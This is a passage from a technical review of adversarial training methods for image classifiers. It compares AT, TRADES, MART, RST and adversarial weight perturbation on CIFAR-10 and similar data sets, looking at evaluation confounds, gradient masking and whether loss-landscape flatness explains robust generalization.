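*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* lists results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 under several attacks. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The last column is the difference between PGD-20 and AutoAttack.

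| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW | SPSA | AutoAttack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.07% | 56.10% | 54.19% | 61.40% | 52.60% | 3.50 |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 54.20% | 61.10% | 53.08% | 3.25 |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% | 58.90% | 51.10% | 7.46 |
| RST | 89.69% | 62.60% | 60.47% | 67.60% | 59.53% | 3.07 |

Among the three methods without extra data, MART ranks first under PGD-20 but last under AutoAttack. It loses more than twice as much robustness between the two attacks as any other method in the table. RST is far ahead of all three under both attacks.

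The other columns help explain MART's fall. Under a 100-step PGD attack, MART led AT by 2.1 points when the attack used cross-entropy, but by only 0.4 when it used the CW loss (the CW column). Most of MART's advantage over AT therefore depends on the attack using cross-entropy. AT and TRADES are about 5 points more accurate under SPSA than under PGD-20, while MART's accuracy is almost the same under both, so gradients evidently help an attacker less against MART than against the other two methods.

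The table has several weaknesses as a comparison. Wu and colleagues reported the highest robustness that any checkpoint reached on the test images, separately for each attack, so the PGD-20 and AutoAttack figures in one row can describe different networks. They probably do in the TRADES and RST rows, because the AutoAttack figures there, 53.08% and 59.53%, are the same as the AutoAttack leaderboard's figures for the models those groups had released. MART's clean accuracy, PGD and CW figures match those in the original MART paper, so that row may not come from a new training run either.

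RST also used a WRN-28-10, while the others used the larger WRN-34-10. The extra images can explain RST's lead, but the smaller network cannot, since it should put RST at a disadvantage. The order of AT and TRADES is less certain because they differ by only 0.2 points under PGD-20 and 0.5 under AutoAttack, and Wu and colleagues say only that the standard deviation across five runs was below 0.4 points. MART's fall is much larger than this variation, and later studies with other networks also found it.

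The name "PGD-20" does not fully specify the attack. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) points out that the test code for TRADES started PGD from a random point, contrary to the description in the TRADES paper. The 2020 paper therefore includes a second set of tests with a random start, to compare its own method fairly.

### Weight decay, batch normalization and the attack's starting point

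Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, investigated why AT had done so well for Rice and colleagues. Early stopping did not fully explain it, because the released TRADES code also stopped early, and because AT had scored much higher for Rice and colleagues than for Mądry and colleagues even without early stopping.

They compared the training settings of 21 published methods on CIFAR-10. Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batches from 32 to 256 images, and training from 30 to 300 epochs. Between TRADES and the AT of Rice and colleagues, they identified three differences that had little to do with either method's main idea:

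| Setting | TRADES | AT of Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Batch-norm mode during the training attack | Evaluation | Training |
| Starting point of the training attack | Small Gaussian shift | Uniformly random within the budget |

Weight decay made by far the largest difference. For AT on a WRN-34-10, raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased test robustness by 4.5 points under PGD-10 and 3.5 under AutoAttack. Lowering it to 0.0001 instead reduced robustness by 2.6 and 2.3 points. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, so anyone who tuned weight decay on clean images would have missed the effect.

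Networks with low weight decay learn faster and overfit earlier, which could have made the comparison unfair to them. Pang and colleagues checked this by cutting the learning rate for these networks at epoch 40, just before overfitting began. The networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with a weight decay of 0.0005 but remained less robust, so early overfitting does not fully explain the difference.

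Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance. It computes these from the current batch in training mode and uses stored averages in evaluation mode. If the attack runs in training mode, every attack step also changes the stored averages, which the network later uses on test images. Across six network designs, switching the attack to evaluation mode raised the clean accuracy of AT by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robustness under AutoAttack by at most 0.3 points. For TRADES on a WRN-34-10 with a budget of 8/255, the switch added 0.6 points at the lower weight decay and nothing at the higher one.

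Pang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the starting point.

### The ranking with matched settings

The same experiments let us compare AT and TRADES with matching weight decay and batch-norm mode. Each entry gives clean accuracy, PGD-10 robustness and AutoAttack robustness for a WRN-34-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Weight decay, batch-norm mode | AT | TRADES | TRADES's lead under PGD-10 / AutoAttack (points) |
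|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002, training | 86.14 / 52.08 / 48.72% | 84.50 / 54.60 / 50.94% | 2.5 / 2.2 |
| 0.0005, training | 86.07 / 56.60 / 52.19% | 84.04 / 57.41 / 53.83% | 0.8 / 1.6 |
| 0.0005, evaluation | 87.38 / 56.04 / 51.93% | 85.48 / 57.45 / 53.80% | 1.4 / 1.9 |

TRADES is more robust than AT in every row and 1.6 to 2.0 points less accurate on clean images. Its robustness lead is smaller at the higher weight decay, which helps AT more than it helps TRADES.

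Mismatched settings can put either AT or TRADES ahead. With each method's original settings, which give AT the higher weight decay, AT has 56.60% robustness under PGD-10 and TRADES has 54.58%, a lead of 2.0 points for AT. Rice and colleagues had found a lead of 1.8 points under PGD-10 when they reran the released TRADES code, so the difference in weight decay could account for their whole result. When AT instead has the low weight decay and TRADES the high one, TRADES leads by 5.1 points under AutoAttack.

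Changing only the weight decay also moved TRADES back to the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard for models without extra data. With a perturbation budget of 0.031, the retrained WRN-34-10 averaged 54.28% robust accuracy over five runs, compared with 53.08% for the released model. Several newer methods had overtaken the released model by less than a percentage point, and some of them may have done so because of better training settings.

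Pang and colleagues did not retrain MART or RST, and they warn that their conclusions may not hold for other data sets.

### TRADES and MART against a tuned baseline

Gowal, Qin and colleagues included MART and extra data in a larger study, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained a WRN-28-10 with each loss, using a weight decay of 0.0005, and chose checkpoints by their robustness to PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images. For each setting, they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on the validation images. They measured test robustness with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack followed by MultiTargeted. They trained the AT baseline ten times to see how much results varied by chance.

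| Loss | CIFAR-10 only: clean / robust | With 500,000 extra images: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| AT (average of ten runs) | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.93% / 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% / 51.91% | 88.36% / 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% / 51.93% | 90.45% / 58.25% |

TRADES beats AT by 1.1 points without the extra images and by 1.0 with them. Both leads are more than four times the standard deviation of the AT runs (0.23 and 0.25 points, respectively). Each TRADES result is the better of two networks, while each AT result is an average of ten, but with this much variation that difference would favor TRADES by only about 0.13 points. MART matches TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone but is slightly below AT with the extra images, so its benefit is inconsistent.

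The extra images and their pseudo-labels come from Carmon and colleagues, so TRADES with extra images is essentially RST. The table separates the effects of the loss and the data, which the original RST comparison had mixed. Adding the images raises robustness by 7.5 points for TRADES and 7.6 for AT, while changing the loss from AT to TRADES adds about 1 point with or without them. Nearly all of RST's advantage over AT therefore comes from the data. Gowal and colleagues also changed the batch size and the length of training when they added the images, so the 7.5 points are not due to the data alone, but the loss clearly contributes much less.

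MART again looked better under a weak attack. In one extreme case, a WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART and extra images had 71.08% robustness under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger attacks. That drop of more than 10 points is larger than any difference between losses in the table.

### The loss and the training attack

TRADES differs from AT in both its loss and the attack it uses during training. Gowal and colleagues separated the two by combining each loss with three training attacks. One raises the cross-entropy, another the KL divergence, and the third the margin, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct one. These are the results without extra images:

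| Loss | Training attack | PGD-40 on the margin | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Cross-entropy (standard) | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| AT | KL divergence | 50.67% | 48.53% |
| AT | Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% |
| TRADES | KL divergence (standard) | 53.85% | 51.91% |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47% | 51.28% |

Under the stronger attacks, the TRADES loss beats the AT loss by 2.0 to 3.4 points when both use the same training attack, so the advantage comes from the loss. Training TRADES with the cross-entropy attack instead of its own KL attack adds 0.9 points, although with extra images the KL attack was better by 0.5 points.

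The ranking also reversed for AT trained on the margin. This version was the best of the six under PGD-40, which uses the margin too, but it lost 5.9 points under the stronger attacks, leaving it 2 points below standard AT. Testing with the same kind of attack used in training can hide this kind of failure.

### Why the results disagree with the early-stopping claim

Gowal and colleagues concluded that TRADES with early stopping is more competitive than AT, whereas Rice and colleagues had suggested that AT can match it. Both groups stopped both methods early, so early stopping itself does not explain the disagreement.

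Weight decay probably explains much of it, because Gowal and colleagues used the same value for all losses, while the released TRADES code did not use the value that Rice and colleagues chose for AT. The choice of attack also matters. In the table above, standard AT and standard TRADES are nearly tied under PGD-40 (53.87% and 53.85%), and TRADES leads only under the stronger attacks. Pang and colleagues saw a similar change on a WRN-34-20 with matched settings, where AT led by 0.2 points under PGD-10 and TRADES led by 1.0 under AutoAttack. PGD seems to overstate the robustness of AT slightly more than that of TRADES.

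Other differences are less likely to matter. Rice and colleagues selected checkpoints on the test set for this comparison, but they did so for both methods. They also trained each model once, and chance can shift the difference between two runs by several tenths of a point.

The early-stopping claim holds in a weaker form. The original TRADES paper reported a lead of 9.6 points over AT. With good settings and early stopping for both, the lead shrinks to 1 to 2 points, and it depends on how much effort goes into tuning AT. When Gowal and colleagues trained AT with a perturbation budget of 9.6/255 and still tested at 8/255, its robustness rose to 51.81%, 0.1 points below TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher. They saw no similar gain from a larger budget for TRADES. With extra images, the larger budget closed about a third of the gap between AT and TRADES.

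Testing with a running average of the network's weights from training raised the robustness of AT by 1.4 points without extra images. This improved robustness more than switching from AT to TRADES did, though it is unrelated to either loss.

### When TRADES itself looks too robust

Matched settings do not guarantee a stable result, because some TRADES runs go wrong by chance. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) compares ResNet-18s that differ only in their random seed. On CIFAR-100 with β = 3, two such runs gave these results:

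| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network has higher clean and PGD-10 accuracy than the regular one but half its robustness under AutoAttack, so choosing between the two runs by PGD-10 would select the less robust network. Square Attack causes most of the accuracy loss even though it uses no gradients, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

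The study counts a run as unstable if PGD-10 robustness exceeds Square Attack robustness by at least 8 points. The table shows how often runs were unstable with batches of 256 images and a constant learning rate of 0.1.

| β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

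Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. With β = 3 on CIFAR-100, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128, and none were with batches of 512. At β = 1, all three runs failed even with learning rate cuts during training. Their average robustness was 28.8% under PGD-10 but 4.8% under AutoAttack.

The usual CIFAR-10 setting, β = 6, therefore seems fairly safe. Six stable runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39% at 95% confidence, but the ten stable runs on the harder CIFAR-100 make a high rate unlikely. The problem matters more for comparisons that use data sets with many classes or a low β to preserve clean accuracy.

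The KL stability penalty in TRADES appears to be the cause. The penalty is low when the attack fails to separate the clean and attacked predictions. This can happen because the network is stable, or because the loss around each image is so jagged that PGD fails to find adversarial examples. In the unstable runs, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, which would be impossible if the attack were working. When instability set in, the gradient of the KL penalty spiked, while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed steady.

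To detect the problem during training, the study uses the first-order stationary condition. This measures how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it continued in a straight line from the attack's end point:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} \left\langle x' - x^k,\ \nabla_x L(x^k) \right\rangle.$$

Here xᵏ is the image after k attack steps. A value of zero means that no permitted direction increases the loss to first order, so the attack has converged. The value rises sharply in unstable runs, even when PGD-10 robustness hardly changes.

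Some runs recovered on their own after a difficult batch caused a large change in the weights. The proposed remedy imitates this by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch if the measure exceeded a threshold after the previous epoch. Checkpoints are not saved while the measure is too high. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, the remedy reduced the average difference between PGD-10 and AutoAttack from 14.7 to 4.5 points, close to the 4.3 points of regular runs. Robustness under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%.

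### PRBench, 2025

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 229 models to compare defenses against worst-case attacks with defenses against random noise. Its CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 include the robust generalization gaps of AT, TRADES and MART. Training robustness in the table is the gap plus test robustness under PGD-20.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Training robustness, PGD-20 | Gap (points) | Test robustness, PGD-20 | Test robustness, AutoAttack |
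|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 83.83% | 74.5% | 25.0 | 49.46% | 46.34% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 69.3% | 16.1 | 53.15% | 48.99% |
| MART | 82.26% | 71.2% | 17.4 | 53.84% | 46.94% |

MART again ranks first under PGD-20, but TRADES leads it by 2.1 points under AutoAttack. MART's advantage over AT shrinks from 4.4 points under PGD-20 to 0.6 under AutoAttack.

Under PGD-20, TRADES and MART have higher test robustness than AT only because their gaps are smaller, since their training robustness is lower. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' results for fully trained networks. But AT's gap of 25 points is larger than the gap at the end of Rice and colleagues' training log, which suggests that the AT network had trained well past its best checkpoint, so TRADES and MART would probably have smaller leads over AT-ES.

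*PRBench* also tests the AT loss with an attack on the KL divergence, as Gowal and colleagues had done. Clean accuracy rose by 3.7 points and robustness under AutoAttack fell by 1.6, compared with changes of +3.4 and −2.3 in the earlier study. In both independent experiments, borrowing only the attack from TRADES made AT less robust.

### What a fair comparison must fix

None of these studies controls everything that can change the order. For test robustness, Gowal and colleagues come closest, because they trained all the losses with and without extra images and selected checkpoints on separate images. A comparison of training methods has to fix at least the following:

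- Data: Every method needs the same labeled images, the same unlabeled ones and the same mix of the two. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection of 500,000 extra images with a different classifier, the robustness of AT rose by 0.7 points. In another test, reducing the labeled share of each batch from 50% to 30% added almost 1 point. Either change is nearly as large as the lead of TRADES over AT.
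- Network: The size of a method's advantage can depend on it. In the matched experiments of Pang and colleagues with a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES led AT under AutoAttack by 1.6 to 1.9 points on a WRN-34-10 but by only 0.3 to 0.5 on a ResNet-18.
- Schedule: This includes the number of epochs, the learning rate and the batch size, which interact. For AT on a WRN-34-10, increasing the batch from 128 to 512 images lowered PGD-10 robustness from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.5%.
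- Tuning effort: Identical settings can still favor the method they suit best. Each method should get the same number of trials to find its own weight decay, penalty weight and training budget, with validation images deciding among them.
- Checkpoint rule: One rule should apply to all methods, and all attacks should test the same checkpoint. The attack used for selection needs care too, since selecting by PGD-20 can favor a network with masked gradients.
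- Attack: AutoAttack is the minimum, and a study of the gap needs it on training images as well as test images. Pang and colleagues tested a version of AT that stops the training attack early, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. On a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points and cost less than 1 point under PGD-10, which looks like a good bargain. Under AutoAttack, it cost 1.9 to 2.6 points.
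- Repeated runs: With the standard deviation of 0.23 points that Gowal and colleagues measured for AT, two single runs of equally good methods can easily differ by 0.65 points. Averaging five runs of each reduces this to about 0.3. More runs also make it easier to notice a method that usually works but sometimes fails badly, as TRADES does at low β.

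## Whether a flat loss surface explains the smaller gap, 2020 to 2024

Early stopping, the TRADES and MART losses, and unlabeled images all narrow the robust generalization gap of fully trained AT in different ways. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang proposed that each one flattens the weight loss landscape as a side effect. This landscape is how the adversarial loss changes as the network's weights move away from their trained values.

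The idea that a flat loss surface narrows the gap comes from ordinary training. The weights that minimize the loss on the training images are rarely the best ones for new images. If the loss rises slowly around the trained weights, this mismatch does little harm, but if it rises steeply, the loss on new images can be much higher.

### Drawing the landscape

A network has millions of weights, so a plot can show only a slice of the landscape. Wu and colleagues move the weights w along one direction d and plot the average adversarial loss ρ on the training images:

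$$g(\alpha) = \rho(w + \alpha d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in x_i+\mathcal{S}} L(w + \alpha d, x_i', y_i).$$

At α = 0, the curve gives the loss of the trained network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw d at random from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Rescale each filter of d to the length of the matching filter in w. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional layer applies across the whole image.
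3. For each value of α, shift the weights and attack the training images again with PGD, using the shifted network.
4. Average the cross-entropy on these new adversarial examples.

The rescaling is necessary because different weights can produce the same predictions. In a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes no prediction. Without rescaling, the same step would then be small relative to the first layer's weights and large relative to the second's, so the plot would change even though the predictions had not.

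The curves along ten random directions had nearly the same shape. Plotting a surface along two directions led to the same conclusions but took about four days on one graphics card, compared with two hours for a curve.

### Why earlier attempts found no link

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, compared an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 0.0% accuracy under attack, to a robust one with 44.71%. Their loss surfaces looked equally flat when the weights changed and differed clearly only when the image changed. Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, expected adversarial training to flatten the loss landscape but found that the ordinary network had the smoothest one.

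Wu and colleagues argue that these plots underestimate the adversarial loss as the weights move, because they keep using adversarial examples generated for the original network, which are no longer the worst ones for the shifted network. Suppose the loss is 1.5 at the trained weights. After a shift, the old examples might give a loss of 1.7 and new ones 2.6, so the plot would show a rise of 0.2 instead of 1.1.

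This could make a sharp landscape look flat, but it doesn't readily explain why adversarial training looked sharper than ordinary training. AT makes new adversarial examples throughout training, but Prabhu and colleagues made one per image in advance and fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-32 on the clean and altered images. They suggested that fine-tuning itself might lead to sharper landscapes and that the networks might memorize the fixed changes.

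### Flatness and the gap move together

Wu and colleagues found a link between the robust generalization gap and the sharpness of the loss landscape during adversarial training of a PreAct ResNet-18. They generated new adversarial examples at every point on the landscape. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. The gap was small and the landscape flat before the peak, but the gap widened and the landscape sharpened afterward.

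The gap also widened at about the same time as the loss landscape sharpened under other learning-rate schedules and on other data sets. With cosine and cyclic schedules, both changes came later in training. On SVHN, both began around epoch 10. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100, in two other network designs and under the Euclidean norm. But the network fits its training images better during this period, and that could cause both changes.

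Among AT, TRADES, MART, RST and AT-ES, methods with smaller gaps also had flatter loss landscapes. AT had the largest gap and the sharpest landscape, and AT-ES had the smallest gap and the flattest landscape. The comparison covers only five networks, with flatness judged by eye, and AT-ES is not an independent case because it is an earlier stage of AT. Wu and colleagues also note that flatness improves test robustness only if training robustness is high.

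### Adversarial weight perturbation

If flatness narrows the gap, training for flatness directly should narrow it too. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does this by changing the weights as well as the images in the worst direction:

$$\min_w \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \rho(w + v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l.$$

Here v is the change to the weights, 𝒱 is the set of permitted changes, and γ limits the change in each layer to a fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. For example, suppose the worst permitted change raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.6 for one set of weights, and from 0.3 to 0.32 for another. The AT objective is lower for the first set, but the AWP objective is lower for the second, which has a worse fit but a flatter loss surface.

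With the default settings, one training step of AT with AWP goes as follows:

1. Attack each image in the batch with PGD-10, using the current network.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, and take one step that raises this loss. The step in each layer has length γ times the length of its weights.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights, using the same attacked images.
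4. Undo the shift and apply the new gradient to the original weights.

Each image gets its own perturbation, and all images in the batch share one perturbation of the weights. For TRADES, MART and RST, each method's own loss replaces the AT loss.

### What AWP gained

Wu and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18s five times per setting and tested them with PGD-20. Each cell lists the result for AT first and AT with AWP second.

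| Data set and norm | Best test robustness | Last test robustness | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum | 52.79% / 55.39% | 44.44% / 54.73% | 85.57% / 82.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 69.15% / 72.69% | 65.93% / 72.08% | 89.57% / 90.18% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum | 27.22% / 30.71% | 20.82% / 30.28% | 56.33% / 54.19% |
| SVHN, maximum | 53.36% / 59.12% | 44.49% / 55.87% | 92.18% / 93.85% |

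On CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm, AWP raised robustness at the last checkpoint by 10.3 points, with 7.7 from a smaller decline late in training and 2.6 from a better peak. The better peak matters more for comparison with early stopping, which already avoids the decline. In the same experiment, AWP improved on AT-ES, unlike cutout, mixup and weight penalties, but clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

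Under AutoAttack, AWP added 1.4 points to AT on a wide network, 3.1 to TRADES and to MART, and 0.5 to RST. Part of the gain for TRADES may come from weight decay, because the AWP version used more of it than the released TRADES model. Pang and colleagues gained 1.2 points from that change alone.

Increasing γ flattened the loss landscape and narrowed the gap further, but test robustness was highest when γ was about 0.001 to 0.005. The gap was smallest at γ = 0.02, although both training and test robustness had fallen by then.

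Random changes to the weights, a useful control, barely affected the loss landscape or test robustness when they were up to 30% of the size of the weights. At 100%, they made the landscape about as flat as AWP did at 0.5%, but the network fitted its training images badly and test robustness fell. Two networks can therefore have similarly flat landscapes and very different test robustness.

### The PAC-Bayes argument and the reviewers' objections

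All four NeurIPS reviewers of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* criticized its lack of theory. The published paper includes an argument from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a network after random noise u changes its weights. Let ρ now count errors under attack on the n training images, let ρ with the subscript 𝒟 be the same error over all images, and let P be a distribution over weights that does not depend on the training images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

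$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho_{\mathcal{D}}(w+u)] \le \rho(w) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)] - \rho(w)}_{\text{flatness}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P) + \ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Subtracting ρ(w) from both sides gives a bound on the gap. Wu and colleagues set the noise in proportion to the size of the weights, which makes the last term constant, so training can tighten the bound only by flattening the loss surface. AWP reduces the worst case of the flatness term, which is at least as large as its average.

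The argument motivates AWP but does not explain the measured gaps, because it bounds the error of the noisy network rather than the trained one. The bound is also too loose to be informative. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so to keep the total noise within AWP's limit at γ = 0.01, the standard deviation per weight can be at most about 0.000003 times the length of the whole weight vector. With 50,000 training images, the paper's formula then gives a constant of about 7, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

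One reviewer objected that training could reduce the difference ρ(w + v) − ρ(w) by raising ρ(w), and suggested penalizing the absolute value or square of the difference. If the worst-case search is exact, the difference is never negative, because v = 0 is allowed, so taking the absolute value would change nothing. Training also minimizes ρ(w + v), not only the difference, so raising ρ(w) alone would not lower the objective.

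Two reviewers expected AWP to at least double training time, but the paper reports an increase of about 8%. Counting gradient computations supports the lower figure. AT with PGD-10 needs ten for the attack and one for the update, and AWP adds one more, an increase of about 9%. The relative increase would be much larger with a one-step attack. One reviewer also noted that AWP lowers clean accuracy, and the table shows this for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under the maximum norm.

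### Measuring flatness instead of judging it by eye

Stutz and colleagues showed that plots can mislead. AT became more robust with smaller batches or with Adam, a different optimizer, but its landscape looked less flat. AT with AWP looked flat in random directions and very sharp in the worst ones. They therefore defined a numerical measure, the average rise in adversarial loss when the weights change at random:

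$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} L(w+\nu, x', y)\right] - \max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} L(w, x', y).$$

A second measure takes the maximum over the weight changes ν instead of the average. For both measures, lower values mean a flatter loss surface. The random changes used for the average can be up to half the length of each layer's weights, while the worst-case changes used for the maximum are limited to 0.075% of that length because the loss rises so quickly in those directions.

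Both measures are scale-invariant because the changes are tied to the size of each layer. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of curvature, depends on the scale of the weights. When Stutz and colleagues doubled that scale for one AT network, the eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505, and when they halved it, the eigenvalue rose to 7,936, although robustness stayed the same.

They applied the measures to AT, TRADES, MART, AWP, self-supervision and unlabeled images. They also varied activation functions, learning-rate schedules, weight decay, data augmentation and label smoothing. The table shows the gaps under AutoAttack for some of these networks at the end of training.

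| Method | Gap (points) | Average-case measure | Worst-case measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 52.1 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| AT with label smoothing | 53.2 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| TRADES | 40.9 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| MART | 40.2 | 0.73 | 3.17 |
| AT with AWP | 11.2 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AT with unlabeled images | 5.7 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Except for label smoothing, the average-case flatness measure roughly follows the robust generalization gap, while the worst-case measure follows it less closely. AWP trains against worst-case weight changes but scores slightly worse than TRADES on the worst-case measure. The difference may be noise, since retraining the AT network changed its score from 6.5 to 5.1.

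Across all the models Stutz and colleagues tested, the correlation between average-case flatness and adversarial loss on test images was 0.85. It was 0.54 for worst-case flatness and only 0.27 when they measured average-case flatness on clean images. They gave no correlation coefficient for the gap in loss, but when they plotted it, they found that it tended to be smaller for flatter models. Early stopping consistently led to flatter points.

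Confidence may account for part of the correlation of 0.85. Suppose a two-class network gives the wrong class a score 2 higher than the correct one, and a change in the weights raises this lead to 3. The cross-entropy rises from 2.1 to 3.0. Tripling all the scores would make it rise from 6.0 to 9.0 instead. The more confident network would have a higher test loss and a sharper landscape but give the same answers. Label smoothing, which discourages confidence, almost halved the average-case measure without narrowing the gap in accuracy.

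### Flatness in 1,344 models

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (NeurIPS 2023), Kim, Park and colleagues tested how flatness relates to the gap itself. They trained 1,344 models on CIFAR-10, varying the network, loss, number of attack steps, batch size, data augmentation, extra data, early stopping and use of AWP. They measured the gap with PGD-10 and calculated flatness on the training images, whereas Stutz and colleagues had mainly used test images.

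The table gives each measure's Kendall rank correlation with the gap, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Higher values of the first three measures mean a sharper landscape, so their correlations should be positive if Wu and colleagues are right. The middle column includes only models with a cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. The last column compares models within narrow ranges of that loss.

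| Measure | All models | Training loss up to 1.5 | Similar training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Rise in loss in the worst direction, attacked images | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity of the error rate to random weight noise, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Cross-entropy on attacked training images | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |
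| Size of the loss gradient with respect to the clean image | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |

The one strong positive correlation for flatness, 0.59, comes largely from mixing robust and non-robust models. A network that already fails on every attacked image can't make more errors when its weights change, so it counts as perfectly flat by this measure, and its gap is also zero. The correlation fell to 0.26 among models with low training loss and became negative among models with similar training loss. Kim and colleagues describe high values of this measure as flat, but under their formula high values mean a sharp loss surface, and the table follows the formula.

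Training loss predicts the gap much better than flatness does, partly because a lower loss on attacked training images usually means higher training robustness, which is one of the two terms in the gap. To control for this in ordinary training, researchers can stop every run at the same cross-entropy before comparing flatness. TRADES and MART minimize other losses, so Kim and colleagues grouped the finished models by cross-entropy instead. Within these groups, flatness had little connection with the gap.

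Early stopping is another confounder. Among models with low training loss but no early stopping, those with a flatter clean loss tended to have larger gaps. With early stopping, this correlation almost disappeared. Conclusions about flatness can therefore depend on which checkpoints a study includes.

The results of Kim and colleagues and of Stutz and colleagues are compatible. When Kim and colleagues compared the average-case measure with test robustness instead of the gap, the correlation was −0.42, so flatter models tended to be more robust on new images. Their main experiment used only residual networks and PGD-10, although AutoAttack gave similar gaps for 28 of the 30 public models they checked.

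### The Weight-Curvature Index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, argue that flatness should be combined with the size of the weights. Their index is

$$\mathrm{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2 \cdot \mathrm{Tr}(H_k)},$$

where ‖W_k‖ is the length of layer k's weights and Tr(H_k), the trace of the Hessian, adds up the curvature of the adversarial loss over those weights. Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 without changing the predictions multiplies the first factor by 100 and divides the second by 100, so the index stays the same.

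The index also comes from a PAC-Bayes bound. For noise with variance σ² in a layer, one term of the bound is proportional to ‖W‖²/σ² and another is at most Tr(H)σ². Since more noise lowers the first term but raises the second, some variance minimizes their sum. That minimum is proportional to √(‖W‖² Tr(H)), and adding it up over the layers gives the index. The derivation assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic around the trained weights. It also drops another term of the bound, on the assumption that this term rises and falls with the curvature term.

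In AT runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the index rose along with the gap during robust overfitting. Xu and Zhang then trained with a schedule that adjusted the learning rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold after epoch 100. With this schedule, robustness on CIFAR-10 was 53.80% at the best checkpoint and 52.98% at the end of training, compared with 53.04% and 46.35% for the standard schedule.

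Most of this benefit came from avoiding the late decline. The adjustment may work much like early stopping, because a very low learning rate keeps the network close to its best checkpoint. Thresholds from 10 to 100 gave similar results, so the exact value of the index seems to matter little. Training with the same learning rates but without the index would show whether the index itself helps. The Hessian trace also takes a lot of computation, and the index fluctuates widely during training.

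### Correlation and cause

Within single adversarial training runs, it is well established that the loss surface sharpens as the robust generalization gap grows. Across methods, the correlation depends on the measure of flatness, the checkpoints and the models' training loss, so flatness does not reliably predict which of two methods has the smaller gap.

Adding AWP to AT raises test robustness and narrows the gap. This intervention doesn't show that flatness alone causes the improvement, because AWP also changes how well the network fits its training images and makes the weights in deeper layers smaller. The benefit over early stopping is modest under stronger attacks. In the AutoAttack results of Stutz and colleagues, AT reached 45.4% and AT with AWP 46.4% when both were stopped early, a difference within sampling error.

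A more direct test would compare networks that have equal training robustness but different flatness, with as little else changed as possible. The groups with similar training loss in Kim and colleagues' study come closest to this, and they provide almost no evidence that flatness causes a smaller gap.

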